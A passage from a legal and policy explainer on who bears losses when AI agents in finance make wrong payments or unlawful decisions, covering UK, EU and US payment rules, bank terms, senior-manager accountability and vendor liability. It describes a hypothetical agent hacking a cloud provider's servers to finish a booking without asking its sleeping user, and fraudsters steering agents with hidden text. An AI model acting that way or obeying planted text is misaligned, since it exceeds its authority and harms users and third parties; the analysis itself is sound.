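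If that argument fails, a second set of UK protections may apply. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims of *authorised push payment fraud*, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending him money. The rules protect consumers, charities and very small businesses, and cover bank transfers within the UK but not card payments. Freshfields (2026) explains that the sending and receiving firms share the cost equally, up to £85,000 per claim, and suggests that regulators might treat fraud against agents the same way. If they did, the customer who lost £900 would get back at least £800, because her bank may deduct up to £100.

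But the rules define the fraud as one that deceives "a consumer", and RUSI notes that the rules do not address cases where the fraudster deceives software instead. The bank could call the payment authorised because she had delegated it, and then refuse reimbursement because nobody had deceived her. It would be hard to justify leaving her with less protection than if she had fallen for the fake shop herself. Regulators could solve this by stating that deceiving a customer's agent counts as deceiving the customer.

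PSD2 has no equivalent scheme, so an EU customer whose payment counts as authorised has no general right to a refund. The EU is replacing PSD2 with a directive, PSD3, and a Payment Services Regulation that will apply directly in every member state. In April, *It's... PSD3 Time! Well, Almost* (2026) gave 2027 or 2028 as the expected start for both. Under the political agreement of November 2025, banks would have to refund consumers deceived by a fraudster posing as their bank, if the consumers report the fraud to the police and the bank. The rule would not cover consumers deceived by a fraudster posing as a merchant, such as a furniture shop.

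Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether a payee's name matches the account number, and warn the payer if it doesn't. That warning helps only if somebody reads it, and an agent instructed to finish a purchase may dismiss it, as the Citigroup trader dismissed his 711 warnings.

The table gives the customer's likely share of the 900, before she returns any goods. The figures apply if the money left her account by bank transfer, she told the bank promptly, and she had not broken her duty to protect her login.

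| Cause | US | UK | EU under PSD2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the limit | $900 | Unsettled: nothing if the limit defines her consent, £900 if her login does | Unsettled, as in the UK |
| A fraudster deceived the agent | Probably $900 | Unsettled: nothing if unauthorised; otherwise up to £100 if the scam rules apply, £900 if they don't | Unsettled: nothing if unauthorised, €900 if authorised |
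| A hacker used her stolen login | $50 | At most £35 | At most €50 |

Two-factor checks will prevent some of these losses. British and EU rules generally require them for online payments, and each approval must be for a specific payee and amount. A customer who expected to pay £300 will probably notice if she has to approve £900 on her phone. But having to approve payments makes an agent less useful, so providers have an incentive to look for exemptions.

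According to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, the UK government asked in a July 2026 consultation whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change for payments by agents. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA has told firms to consider whether to accept such payments and what liabilities would follow.

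### The terms that American banks wrote

Several American banks acted before legislators did. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises terms that took effect on 24 November. According to this summary, requests through a third-party AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", and the bank may block some tools. The agreement itself seems stricter. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes its new section 15 as deeming an agent's instructions "initiated and authorized directly by you", with no further checks by the bank. The section also makes customers solely responsible for monitoring their agents and states that use is "AT YOUR OWN RISK".

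Wells Fargo already had similar terms for human helpers. The May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) treated everything a customer's delegate did as authorised, including transactions "you did not want or intend", and made the customer solely responsible for them unless "prohibited by applicable law". The bank has in effect applied to software the rule that Regulation E already applies to a co-worker who borrows a customer's card.

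Under terms that Citi changed in November, a customer who gives another company's agent access to her account is responsible for everything the agent does and for losses if someone hacks it, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). The report also lists PNC and Citizens among the banks that have put responsibility on customers.

These terms matter even at a bank that bans agents, because a customer can still give an agent her password. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi said in October it did not let third-party agents log in to accounts or carry out transactions. JPMorgan also announced a block, and Bank of America limited access until it worked out who would be liable for payments that AI authorises.

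### Can a contract override the statute?

American banks cannot contract out of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, because section 914 forbids any agreement in which a consumer waives her rights under the Act. The UK and the EU have similar bans.

The ban does not help the customer in the first case, because the Act gives her no right to a refund that a contract could take away. She gave the agent her login and it misunderstood her instructions, so she would bear the $900 loss even if her contract never mentioned AI.

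The result is different if a hacker took the money. The Act defines which transfers are authorised, so a bank cannot make the hacker's transfer authorised by calling it that in a contract. If Citi's terms make a customer pay for a theft by someone she never gave her login to, they conflict with the Act, and a court should not hold her liable for more than the Act allows. A bank could still argue that the hacker took over the agent and made it pay, which would return the dispute to the question of deception. If a court found the statute unclear on that question, a term that deems every instruction authorised might influence its decision, although the court should first decide what the statute means.

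An unenforceable term can still save a bank money. A customer who reads that she uses her agent at her own risk may never report a theft, and if she waits too long, she loses protection she had. The SEC has the same concern about clauses in which investment advisers disclaim liability. Wording such as "unless prohibited by applicable law" makes a term easier to defend in court but does little to help a customer who doesn't know the law.

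### Why the banks did it, and the case against them

Banks can reasonably complain that when a customer tells an agent to spend $300 and it spends $900, they see only the $900 payment. They also did not choose the agent and cannot test it. Albu reports that Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and worries that customers may be unable to trace funds that an agent has moved. RUSI reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned about "rogue agents". If banks had to refund the losses from every misread instruction, they would be insuring other companies' software without being able to control its quality or charge for the risk.

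Banks also have a commercial interest in keeping agents out. According to Albu, US lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. A bank that blocks an agent may protect a customer from fraud, but it also keeps cheap deposits, and we can't tell from its public reasons how much each motive counts.

Consumer advocates in the United States, including the National Consumer Law Center, argued well before these terms that the Act should also protect people whom a fraudster deceives into paying. Their argument is stronger for agents, because a customer can sometimes learn to recognise a scam but cannot see text that a fraudster has hidden from human readers. *AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks* (Barrett and Olinger, 2026) reports experts' calls for safeguards, spending limits and oversight to prevent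 costly mistakes. The customer can set a spending limit, but whether the agent stays within it depends on the company that built the agent.

The banks' terms don't mention that company. According to PYMNTS, a New York enforcement attorney told the November panel that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This makes sense for the misread chairs, because neither the bank nor the customer could have corrected the software. It is less clear for the hidden text, which the provider's filters or the bank's fraud checks might have caught.

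### California's inquiry

California is examining whether major banks unfairly make customers bear losses from payments made by their own AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), published on 8 December. Orrick's *Chopra says new California consumer protection agency will investigate AI* (2026) reports that Rohit Chopra, a former director of the CFPB who now heads California's Business and Consumer Services Agency, had already announced on 31 August that the agency would investigate whether companies use AI to undermine long-standing consumer protections.

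A state has some advantages over a customer with a $900 loss. Wells Fargo's May agreement requires arbitration for most disputes and waives class actions, but California is not a party to it. California could argue under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful and unfair business practices, that a term is unlawful because it contradicts the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, or unfair because it misleads customers about their rights.

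California's powers over these banks are limited, though. Citi, Wells Fargo, PNC and Citizens all run national banks, which federal officials supervise. The Supreme Court held in *Cuomo v Clearing House Association* (2009) that a state may sue a national bank to enforce valid state law but may not inspect its records the way a supervisor does. California could challenge the wording of the banks' terms without an inspection, because the terms are public. It would probably need cooperation or a lawsuit to find out how many hacked customers the banks turned away.

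### Signed mandates

Payment companies are trying to supply the missing evidence of what the customer allowed. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with partners including Mastercard and American Express. It relies on *mandates*, digital records that the customer signs with a cryptographic key so that any later change is detectable.

1. An **intent mandate** records what the agent may buy when the customer is absent, including conditions such as a price limit and an expiry time. It also contains the agent's own restatement of her request.
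2. A **cart mandate** records the exact goods and price. If the customer is present, she signs it before the agent pays.
3. A **payment mandate** tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part, and whether the customer was present.

The restatement could prevent the misreading. If it read "chairs at up to $300 each", the customer could correct it before she signed. If it read "$300 in total", software could compare the limit with a cart of $900 and stop the purchase. Card networks can also give an agent a substitute card number, or *token*, that works only within set limits. Mastercard announced such tokens for agents in April 2025. A token with a $300 limit would protect her better than evidence afterwards, because the $900 payment would fail.

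*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a more general version for any organisation that deals with customers' agents. Each registered agent would carry a credential that identifies its customer and the scope of its authority. The bank's systems would check the credential when the agent makes a request, and refuse anything outside that scope or refer it to the customer. The customer would also get a verifiable record of what the agent did in her name.

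Such records would change the outcome of more disputes in Britain and the EU than in the United States. In Britain and the EU the test is consent, so a signed limit of £300 that the bank could have checked is close to decisive. Under Regulation E, a customer who gave her agent access is liable even if she can prove that it exceeded its authority. To avoid liability, she would have to argue that the mandate gave the bank advance notice that payments above $300 were unauthorised. But the exception refers to notice that a person's transfers are *no longer* authorised, which is slightly different from notice of a limit set at the start.

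A mandate can also be evidence against the customer. If she signed one for "$300 each" without reading it, the bank has her signature on the mistaken terms. A signature proves only that someone used her key, so a thief who gets into her phone may be able to produce a flawless mandate for $900. The British and EU rule that a bank's record of a correct login does not necessarily prove consent would then matter as much for signed mandates as for passwords.

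## Personal accountability of senior managers and supervisors

When a bank refunds a customer or pays a fine because of what its software did, its shareholders bear the cost. The executive who deployed the software may lose nothing, so several countries let regulators act against individuals as well. The UK requires firms to name those individuals in advance. US regulators usually have to find a person who broke the rules and then ask who was supervising that person.

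### How the UK regime works

The Senior Managers Regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers most firms that the FCA and the PRA regulate. Under its *duty of responsibility*, a regulator can act against a manager if the firm broke a regulatory requirement, the manager was responsible for the activities involved, and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach.

1. **The activity was in her area.** A *statement of responsibilities* sets out which parts of the business each senior manager answers for. Firms must also allocate certain responsibilities that the PRA prescribes, according to the Bank of England, and one of these is compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules.
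2. **The firm broke a regulatory requirement** in that area while she was responsible for it.
3. **She did not take reasonable steps** to prevent the breach from happening or continuing.

The regulator has to prove all three on the balance of probabilities, so the manager wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. However, a regulator may treat missing records as a sign that she did too little. A 2013 Act would have made a bank manager liable when her area broke the rules unless she proved that she had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament replaced this presumption in 2016, before the regulators had used it.

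Under its guidance, the FCA compares a senior manager's conduct with what a competent manager in the same position would have done at the time, without hindsight. It considers what the manager knew or should have known, whether they delegated sensibly, and how they reacted when a problem appeared.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a second ground for action, the regulators' conduct rules. These require a senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm controls her area effectively and that the area complies with regulation. Here the FCA looks for "personal culpability", meaning her conduct was deliberate or fell below a reasonable standard. Another conduct rule allows her to delegate only to an appropriate person, whom she must oversee. A software agent is not a person, so she would have to delegate to an employee who runs it.

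The regulator can fine or censure the manager, restrict her role, or ban her from the industry if she is unfit to work in it. She can challenge the decision in the Upper Tribunal, which hears the case afresh. FCA rules forbid her firm from paying an FCA fine for her.

### Which manager answers for an agent

The regime has no senior management role specifically for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects regulators to look first at the chief operations officer, who normally runs the technology, and the chief risk officer, who oversees the firm's controls. But it doubts that the head of a business area could avoid responsibility by blaming either of them. In the leaking-pipe case, the head of claims would still have to ensure that the insurer handles claims properly, even if a colleague had chosen and installed the agent.

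The FCA and the PRA told Parliament that they saw no need for a dedicated AI post. A single head of AI would be easier to identify as responsible after a failure. But at an insurer, for example, that person would probably know little about claims for gradual damage to pipes, and the head of claims would have less reason to ask why refusals had risen.

Under the *certification regime*, a firm must check every year that certain staff below the senior managers are fit for their jobs. The FCA's list of those jobs includes approving trading algorithms and monitoring whether they comply with the rules, but it has no equivalent entry for approving agents that lend or handle claims.

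### The fine on TSB's technology chief

Regulators have not yet used the regime against a manager over an autonomous agent. The closest precedent, described in the PRA's *Final Notice* to Carlos Abarca (2023), concerns a failed computer migration at TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. Abarca was TSB's chief information officer and the senior manager responsible for its relationship with SABIS, the supplier that built and ran the new system. SABIS belonged to TSB's Spanish owner, Sabadell, and Abarca had previously run SABIS's Spanish arm.

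- **Before the migration:** TSB had moved a few services to the new system early, and each move had caused problems. Abarca did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS was up to the job.
- **5 April 2018:** SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the system would be ready. Some tests were unfinished, and one of the four outside suppliers that SABIS considered critical had not yet confirmed that it was ready.
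- **17 April:** Abarca assured the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared. He wrote, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He had not asked SABIS for an updated letter, and the board papers did not include the original.
- **20 to 22 April:** TSB moved its customers to the new system. The data arrived safely, but online, telephone and branch banking failed. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took about eight months to resolve it fully.

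The PRA found that the letters from SABIS and its suppliers were partly statements of "good intention or expectation" and that Abarca had relied on them too heavily. TSB had to oversee the work as well as have contracts that met the outsourcing rules. The PRA had already fined TSB £18.9 million.

The Prudential Regulation Authority based Abarca's fine on his income of £777,357 in the tax year before the failure. It took 15% of that, or £116,600, and reduced it by 30% because he settled, which left £81,620. It did not find that he had acted dishonestly, deliberately or recklessly.

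Much of this also applies to agents. A bank that buys an agent often depends on a vendor that depends on a model developer, as TSB depended on SABIS and its suppliers. Most firms in the UK regulators' survey relied mainly on assurances from such suppliers. A manager who approves an agent based on the vendor's test summary, without asking which tests are unfinished or who checked the underlying model, is in much the same position as Abarca.

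The precedent is weaker for failures that begin after launch. TSB had one migration weekend and Abarca gave one written assurance, so the PRA could compare what he wrote with what he knew. An agent may pass its tests and start making bad loans six months later, when the manager has signed nothing since launch. The regulator would then have to show that her monitoring was inadequate.

Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* notes that the findings concerned Abarca's own conduct, and that it remains to be seen whether a manager can be liable for subordinates' failings. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of reasonable steps. The PRA said his conduct fell outside "the range of reasonable responses", which implies that a manager who chooses a reasonable option is not liable merely because another would have worked better.

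### The 2026 debate over reasonable steps

Managers have asked what check on an agent would be equivalent to checking SABIS's letter. The Treasury Committee, a committee of MPs, took up the question in its report *Artificial intelligence in financial services* on 20 January 2026. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Committee thought the FCA and the PRA were doing too little about AI's risks. The Committee called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance senior managers should have before they can be held responsible for harm from AI. It had heard that some managers struggled to assess opaque tools and, apparently, that fear of personal liability was slowing adoption.

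The regulators' replies appeared on 16 April. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA pointed to a 2024 update explaining how existing rules apply to AI. The Bank of England denied taking a "wait and see" approach. Its Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

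In July, the Mills Review found that the regime works well while people operate the software, collaborate with it or take its advice, but comes under strain when they only approve key steps or observe. It may then be hard to see how a model reached its decisions, and its behaviour may have drifted since the firm tested it. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes a resulting gap between the outcomes of AI decisions and the regulator's ability to identify "a de facto responsible party".

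That description implies that the problem is identifying who is responsible, but the statement of responsibilities already names that person. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) gives a more convincing account of the Review, in which it is probably clear who is accountable for an agent that a person only observes, but harder for that person to exercise control and prove that she did. The Review proposed no new senior manager posts. Kirk and colleagues report that it suggested clearer guidance on reasonable steps and better tools for testing AI before and after launch.

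The Review was more cautious about the regulator's own software. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* reports that the Review calls on the FCA to develop AI that advises FCA supervisors or requires their approval, but not AI that they only observe.

The FCA published its examples of good and poor practice on 19 October. *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on the FCA's supervision, its contacts with industry, and programmes in which firms test AI with the regulator. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, whose summary appeared in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the guidance covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Latham expects closer scrutiny and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*,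 highlighted the danger of relying too heavily on providers, which was also the problem in Abarca's case.

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued on 18 November that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. His article, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), describes an accountability gap for senior management.

Six days later the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu reports that its reminder about senior managers' responsibility also covers systems a firm buys. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls they need in real time and under stress. The FCA also plans a "policy sprint" on agents with firms and technology providers.

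This statement only partly answers Rundle. It covers what a manager has to understand, but she also needs to know how many files to sample, what error rate should make her stop the agent, and how far she may trust a vendor's tests. The FCA has good reason not to set one number for every firm, because an error in a mortgage does more harm than one in a marketing email. But it could publish worked cases with its view on whether the manager had done enough.

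### The pending reform

Meanwhile the government is loosening the regime's paperwork. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out changes that would, together with the regulators' own, cut the burden on firms by half. The government plans to:

- repeal the statutory rules on statements of responsibilities and let the regulators write their own;
- let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator, without waiting for approval; and
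- remove the certification regime from statute, with the regulators free to replace it.

The Financial Services and Markets Bill, which contains these changes, entered the House of Lords on 19 May. In July, Simmons & Simmons reported that it had reached the committee stage and could become law by the end of the year, though politics might delay it. The regulators' detailed proposals were due in the second half of 2026.

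None of these changes would remove the duty to take reasonable steps, but they could make it harder to establish who had to take them. Some respondents to the Treasury wanted to update statements only after material or permanent changes. When a lender stops approving its agent's decisions and only observes them, nobody's job title changes, but the head of lending now answers for thousands of decisions that no one on her staff has read. The regulators should treat that as a material change. Kirk and colleagues already advise firms to keep statements up to date as their AI becomes more autonomous.

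### Failure to supervise in the United States

Several firms told the Treasury that the British regime deters foreign candidates, particularly Americans. The US has no general equivalent, but FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. The broker must put a qualified *principal* (a registered supervisor) in charge of each type of business and assign every registered employee to a supervisor. A software agent is not a registered employee, so the broker does not have to assign it to a supervisor, but the principal in charge of the business it works in must still supervise that business.

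*GenAI*, part of FINRA's 2026 report on oversight of brokers, confirms that FINRA's rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. It warns that an agent with a poorly designed reward could optimise its decisions in ways that harm investors. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to involve a person, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. It also suggests keeping logs of prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used. A principal who ignored all these suggestions would find it harder to argue that her supervision was reasonable.

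The SEC can also act against someone who fails "reasonably to supervise" a person who breaks the securities laws. The supervisor has a defence if the firm had procedures that it could reasonably expect to prevent and detect the violation, and if she carried out her duties under those procedures and had no reason to believe that others were ignoring them.

A 1992 case involved three executives at the investment bank Salomon Brothers who learned that a trader, Paul Mozer, had submitted a false bid in an auction of US government debt. They left him in his job and did not report the bid for more than three months. The chief executive, John Gutfreund, paid $100,000 and agreed never to run a securities firm again. He was penalized for how he responded to the warning, and a manager who hears that her software agent is making unlawful loans is in a similar position.

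To bring a failure-to-supervise charge, the SEC must show that the supervisor failed to supervise *another person* who committed a violation. It could show this at Two Sigma, where an employee had changed the models. If a software agent places unlawful orders and no employee did anything wrong, there may be no such person, and the charge may not apply. In the Knight Capital case, the SEC charged only the firm.

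A different provision partly fills the gap. The SEC can order an individual to stop, and sometimes fine her, if she was "a cause" of a violation by someone else, including her own firm, through an act or omission that she should have known would contribute to it. If a broker breaks the Market Access Rule because an executive refused to pay for an automatic stop, the SEC could pursue the executive without finding that a trader broke the law.

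### Singapore, Hong Kong and Australia

These three jurisdictions also ask firms to identify responsible managers, but a failure has very different consequences for the individual. The Hong Kong row covers securities firms, and the Australian row covers banks, insurers and pension funds.

| | Who is named | What must be shown | Sanction on the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Singapore** | Senior managers for core functions; the draft AI guidelines add oversight by the board and senior management | Clear responsibilities, and AI controls in proportion to risk | None for departing from guidelines alone; a ban under separate legislation if unfit |
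| **Hong Kong** | A "manager-in-charge" for each of eight core functions, including IT and risk management | Misconduct by the firm with the manager's consent or connivance, or because of her neglect | Reprimand, loss of licence, a ban, or a fine of up to HK$10 million or three times the profit, whichever is higher |
| **Australia** | "Accountable persons" registered with the regulators | Failure to act with due care, or to take reasonable steps to prevent specified serious breaches | Disqualification and a cut in deferred bonus; no fine for this failure alone |

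The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published draft AI guidelines for consultation in November 2025. Firms would have to keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, complexity and how heavily they rely on it. An agent that acts without review would score high on reliance and need stricter controls. MAS considers compliance with its guidelines when it assesses a firm, so non-compliance would affect the firm before any individual manager.

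Hong Kong's test of neglect is the closest to the British one. In November 2024, its Securities and Futures Commission issued a circular on generative AI that treats investment advice as a high-risk use, for which a person should check the output before it reaches the client. A manager-in-charge who let an agent advise clients without this check would depart from the regulator's written expectations, which would make neglect easier to prove.

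In Australia, the Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and large pension funds since March 2025. Under the statute, reasonable steps include appropriate controls, safeguards against inappropriate delegation, and procedures for finding and fixing problems. This gives managers more guidance than the British statute does, though it doesn't mention software. A manager who loses part of her bonus may feel the sanction as much as Abarca felt his fine, which was about a tenth of a year's income.

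### Forty unlawful loans

Suppose a UK lender's agent decides 10,000 personal loan applications in three months without human review. FCA rules require the lender to assess whether each borrower can afford to repay. For 40 borrowers with irregular work, the agent counts a one-off payment as monthly income and approves loans they cannot afford, so the lender breaks the rules 40 times. Whether its head of lending is also liable depends on the steps she herself took, so she needs a record of them.

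Before the launch, the file should contain:

- her statement of responsibilities, with a note of what the operations and risk chiefs cover;
- the reasons for using an agent, and the error rate of the staff it replaces;
- the lender's own test results for different kinds of borrower, including people with irregular income;
- the vendor's assurances, the questions she asked about them, and the answers;
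- the known weaknesses, and which applications go to a person because of them;
- the limits on the agent, the error rate at which it must stop, and who can switch it off; and
- a plan for checking its decisions, with the figures that will reach her each week.

TLT adds that the file should record what the person "in the loop" has to do, what information she gets, when she can intervene, and how she records a challenge, not just that she remains in the loop.

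Checking plans usually get too little thought. Only 0.4% of the decisions were unlawful, so a random sample of 100 files has about a one-in-three chance of including one. The lender would have to read about 720 files for a 95% chance. But suppose 400 applicants had irregular income and all 40 bad loans were among them. A random sample of 30 files from that group would have about a 96% chance of including a bad loan. A manager who had asked where the agent was likely to fail could find the fault in a day.

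After the discovery, the file should show:

- when the first sign appeared, who saw it, and when it reached her;
- when she stopped the agent or sent the affected applications to staff;
- how the lender searched all 10,000 decisions for the same fault;
- what it did for the 40 borrowers, such as refunding interest and correcting their credit records;
- when it told the FCA, or why it decided that it did not have to; and
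- what it changed, how it tested the change, and who agreed to restart.

The outcome could depend on whether the bad loans came before or after a complaint. If they were spread evenly, the agent made one bad loan in every 250 decisions. Suppose a borrower's complaint revealed the cause after 3,000 decisions, when there were 12 bad loans. For those 12, the regulator would have to show that the testing or monitoring was inadequate. The other 28 came after the complaint. If the complaint reached the head of lending and she left the agent running unchanged, she would have little defence for those 28, because the duty covers breaches that continue. If it never reached her, the regulator would ask why the reports she received left it out.

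She could also point out that her staff used to make the same mistake in 1% of cases. That would be good evidence that deploying the agent was reasonable, but it would not justify leaving a known fault in place.

### Are managers scapegoats?

Complaints about how blame is assigned in finance predate autonomous software agents. Mark Steward, then the FCA's head of enforcement, told a New York audience that firms resent answering for errant staff, staff complain of being scapegoated, and the public thinks regulators miss the people who are really responsible (Steward, 2017).

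Managers have a stronger argument against personal liability when an autonomous agent made the decision. A head of lending may have no access to the model, no training to understand it, and no say over when the developer updates it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in a similar position a *moral crumple zone*, meaning a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had limited control over. A firm may even welcome having one executive take the blame while it keeps selling the product.

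Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of a manager who approves a tool that has tested well, after hearing that it may behave unexpectedly in ways that nobody can yet prevent. She puts imperfect safeguards in place. The tool cuts the average wait from a month to two days and gives 95% of customers the same result as before, but the other 5% suffer serious harm. The law firm sees strong arguments that she is not personally culpable, but considers the point arguable under the current regime.

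The usual reply is that she chose to deploy the tool. She did not have to predict each failure, but she could decide which cases it handled, how quickly to expand it, and what would make her stop it. Whether she acted reasonably in the example should depend on how soon anyone could have noticed the 5%. If she started with a few hundred customers and checked the results, she probably did. The speed of the service is a poor excuse if she gave the tool every case on the first day.

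A senior manager also has a weak defence if she says she could not understand the model, because she could have a person approve the riskiest decisions until she had better evidence. If managers could avoid liability by buying software that nobody can explain, they would have a reason to buy it. Simmons & Simmons reports that the Mills Review also credits the regime with discouraging firms from pursuing growth at all costs and treating fines as a price worth paying. A fine on the company deters an executive whose bonus depends on that growth less than personal liability does.

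The reply fails when the manager did not really choose the agent. A parent company may impose an agent on a subsidiary, or a new head of lending may inherit one that she has no budget to replace. Regulators should ask whether she had the power to limit the agent or switch it off, and how she used that power. If she had no such power, she should have objected in writing, and regulators should examine the conduct of the people who overruled her.

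Elish's worry applies more strongly to junior staff. The conduct rules require almost every employee to act with due skill, care and diligence, so a regulator could in principle pursue an employee who approves two hundred of the agent's refusals in an hour. It would be fairer to pursue the manager who chose the agent and set the employee's workload.

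## When responsibility reaches vendors and model developers

Suppose the lender whose agent approved 40 unaffordable loans had bought that agent from a vendor. The vendor built it around another company's language model, and a third company supplied the tool that reads bank statements. The lender still has to answer to the FCA and its borrowers. It will want to recover its losses from whichever supplier caused the error, and a borrower may want to sue that supplier directly.

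### The firm stays responsible

Under the FCA's outsourcing rules, a bank or investment firm that hands an important function to another company remains fully responsible for meeting its regulatory obligations. The arrangement must not shift responsibility away from the firm's senior staff or change the firm's duties to its clients. The PRA expects the same of banks and insurers. A firm that runs bought software on its own computers may not be outsourcing, but in that case it performs the function itself and is still responsible.

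The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes financial firms fully responsible for compliance when they use outside technology services. For important functions, the contract must also give the firm rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and a way to leave. In the United States, the federal banking regulators said in 2023 guidance that using a third party does not reduce a bank's responsibility. FINRA told brokers much the same in 2021.

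EU supervisors can also oversee the largest suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This oversight does not replace any of the financial firms' own duties.

### What the vendor's contract leaves the firm

The lender's first claim is under its contract with the vendor, but that contract probably protects the vendor. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual terms. The vendor provides the software "as is" and disclaims responsibility for its accuracy. It excludes liability for lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, and caps its total liability at the fees the customer has paid. The vendor may promise to cover claims that the software infringes copyright, but it rarely promises to cover claims by people the agent has harmed.

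Suppose the lender pays £120,000 a year for the agent. The faulty loans cost it £60,000 in refunds, £240,000 to re-examine all 10,000 decisions and £500,000 in lost business. The contract excludes the lost business, and the vendor will argue that the re-examination is an indirect loss. Even if the lender wins that argument, the cap limits its recovery to £120,000, or 15% of its loss. It must also prove that the vendor broke a promise, which is hard if the vendor promised almost nothing.

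Under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a vendor can rely on such limits in its standard terms only if they are reasonable. But courts are reluctant to find a limit unreasonable when the customer is a large business that could have negotiated it. The vendor can also fairly argue that it cannot insure a lender's whole loan book for £120,000 a year.

A regulator's fine is even harder to pass on. In *Safeway Stores v Twigger* (2010), the English Court of Appeal refused to let a supermarket recover a competition fine from the directors and employees it blamed. A court might treat an FCA fine the same way.

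These contracts usually also make the customer responsible for legal compliance, although the supplier largely controls how the agent behaves. According to Clifford Chance, the customer may have no right to see the agent's logs, to override it in real time or to get the supplier's help in an investigation. An EU bank that accepts such terms for an important function may breach DORA even if the agent makes no mistakes.

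FKKS expects some vendors to go further and require "human-in-the-loop" oversight as a condition of the contract. A lender that agreed to this and then let the agent decide alone would breach the contract and could lose its protection for the decisions that nobody reviewed. FKKS points out that none of these terms binds consumers or regulators.

IMDA's working group worried that when every company in the chain disclaims the same risk, the user ends up bearing it. Members asked whether a company should be able to avoid responsibility for an outcome merely by warning that it could happen. The group wanted developers to describe an agent's limits in language users understand, and not to overstate its reliability while relying on sweeping disclaimers. A specific warning is much more useful to the lender than a general statement that AI may behave unexpectedly, which gives the lender nothing to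 act on. If the vendor says that the agent sometimes reads one-off payments as salary, for example, the lender can send applications with such payments to staff.

### Negligence along the chain

The lender has no contract with the model developer, and the borrowers have none with any supplier, so they would have to sue those companies in tort. IMDA's group applied negligence law to a hypothetical case in which Alice tells her AI assistant to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Her details are in a document stored with a cloud provider that is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into the provider's servers to get them. This prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' data, and some of those customers lose money to identity theft. The agent writes in its reasoning that it should ask Alice first, but that she is asleep and the class may fill up.

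The group readily accepted that carelessness by any of the companies could foreseeably harm someone. It was less sure that the companies owed the people harmed a duty of care, because a duty to everyone whom an agent might affect comes close to a duty to the whole world. But developers intend people to use their products at scale and have more control over the agent than anyone else does, which supports imposing a duty on them.

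To decide who had been careless, the group asked what each party controlled:

- The model developer could train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclose where its safeguards were weak.
- The tool provider's browser software worked correctly, so the dispute would be about whether it should have blocked certain actions.
- The company that built the assistant could test it and add approval steps.
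- Alice had told the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive. She could have watched it constantly, but then she would hardly have needed an agent.

Members disagreed most about causation. Some thought courts could handle it, because they already divide blame among several defendants and between defendants and victims. Others thought AI was uniquely difficult, because a claimant may have to examine how a model learned from its training data as well as whether its code is correct, and the companies hold nearly all the information.

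Under English law, if the carelessness of several defendants contributed to the same indivisible loss, the claimant can recover all of it from any one of them, and that company can then seek contributions from the rest. But she first has to prove that at least one of them was careless and that the carelessness made a difference. In the lending case, the model developer can say that the vendor should have tested the system on applicants with irregular incomes, and the vendor can say the same of the lender.

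The group also divided over whether the losses in Alice's case were too remote. Some members saw hacking a server as an abnormal escalation from booking a class, while others repeated that agents' unpredictability is itself foreseeable. The answer depends largely on how broadly a court describes the type of harm. "Financial loss" was foreseeable, but "identity theft after a break-in" perhaps was not. A company that sells an agent for lending has a weaker remoteness argument than the developer of a general-purpose model, because unaffordable loans are exactly the harm a bad lending agent causes.

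### Why courts refuse claims for lost money

A borrower who proves all of this may still lose, because courts often reject negligence claims for *pure economic loss*, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property.

The classic English example is *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972). Workmen carelessly cut a power cable to a factory that was melting metal. The factory recovered £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the lost profit on that batch. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 profit it would have made on four more batches while the power was off, because that loss did not result from damage to its property.

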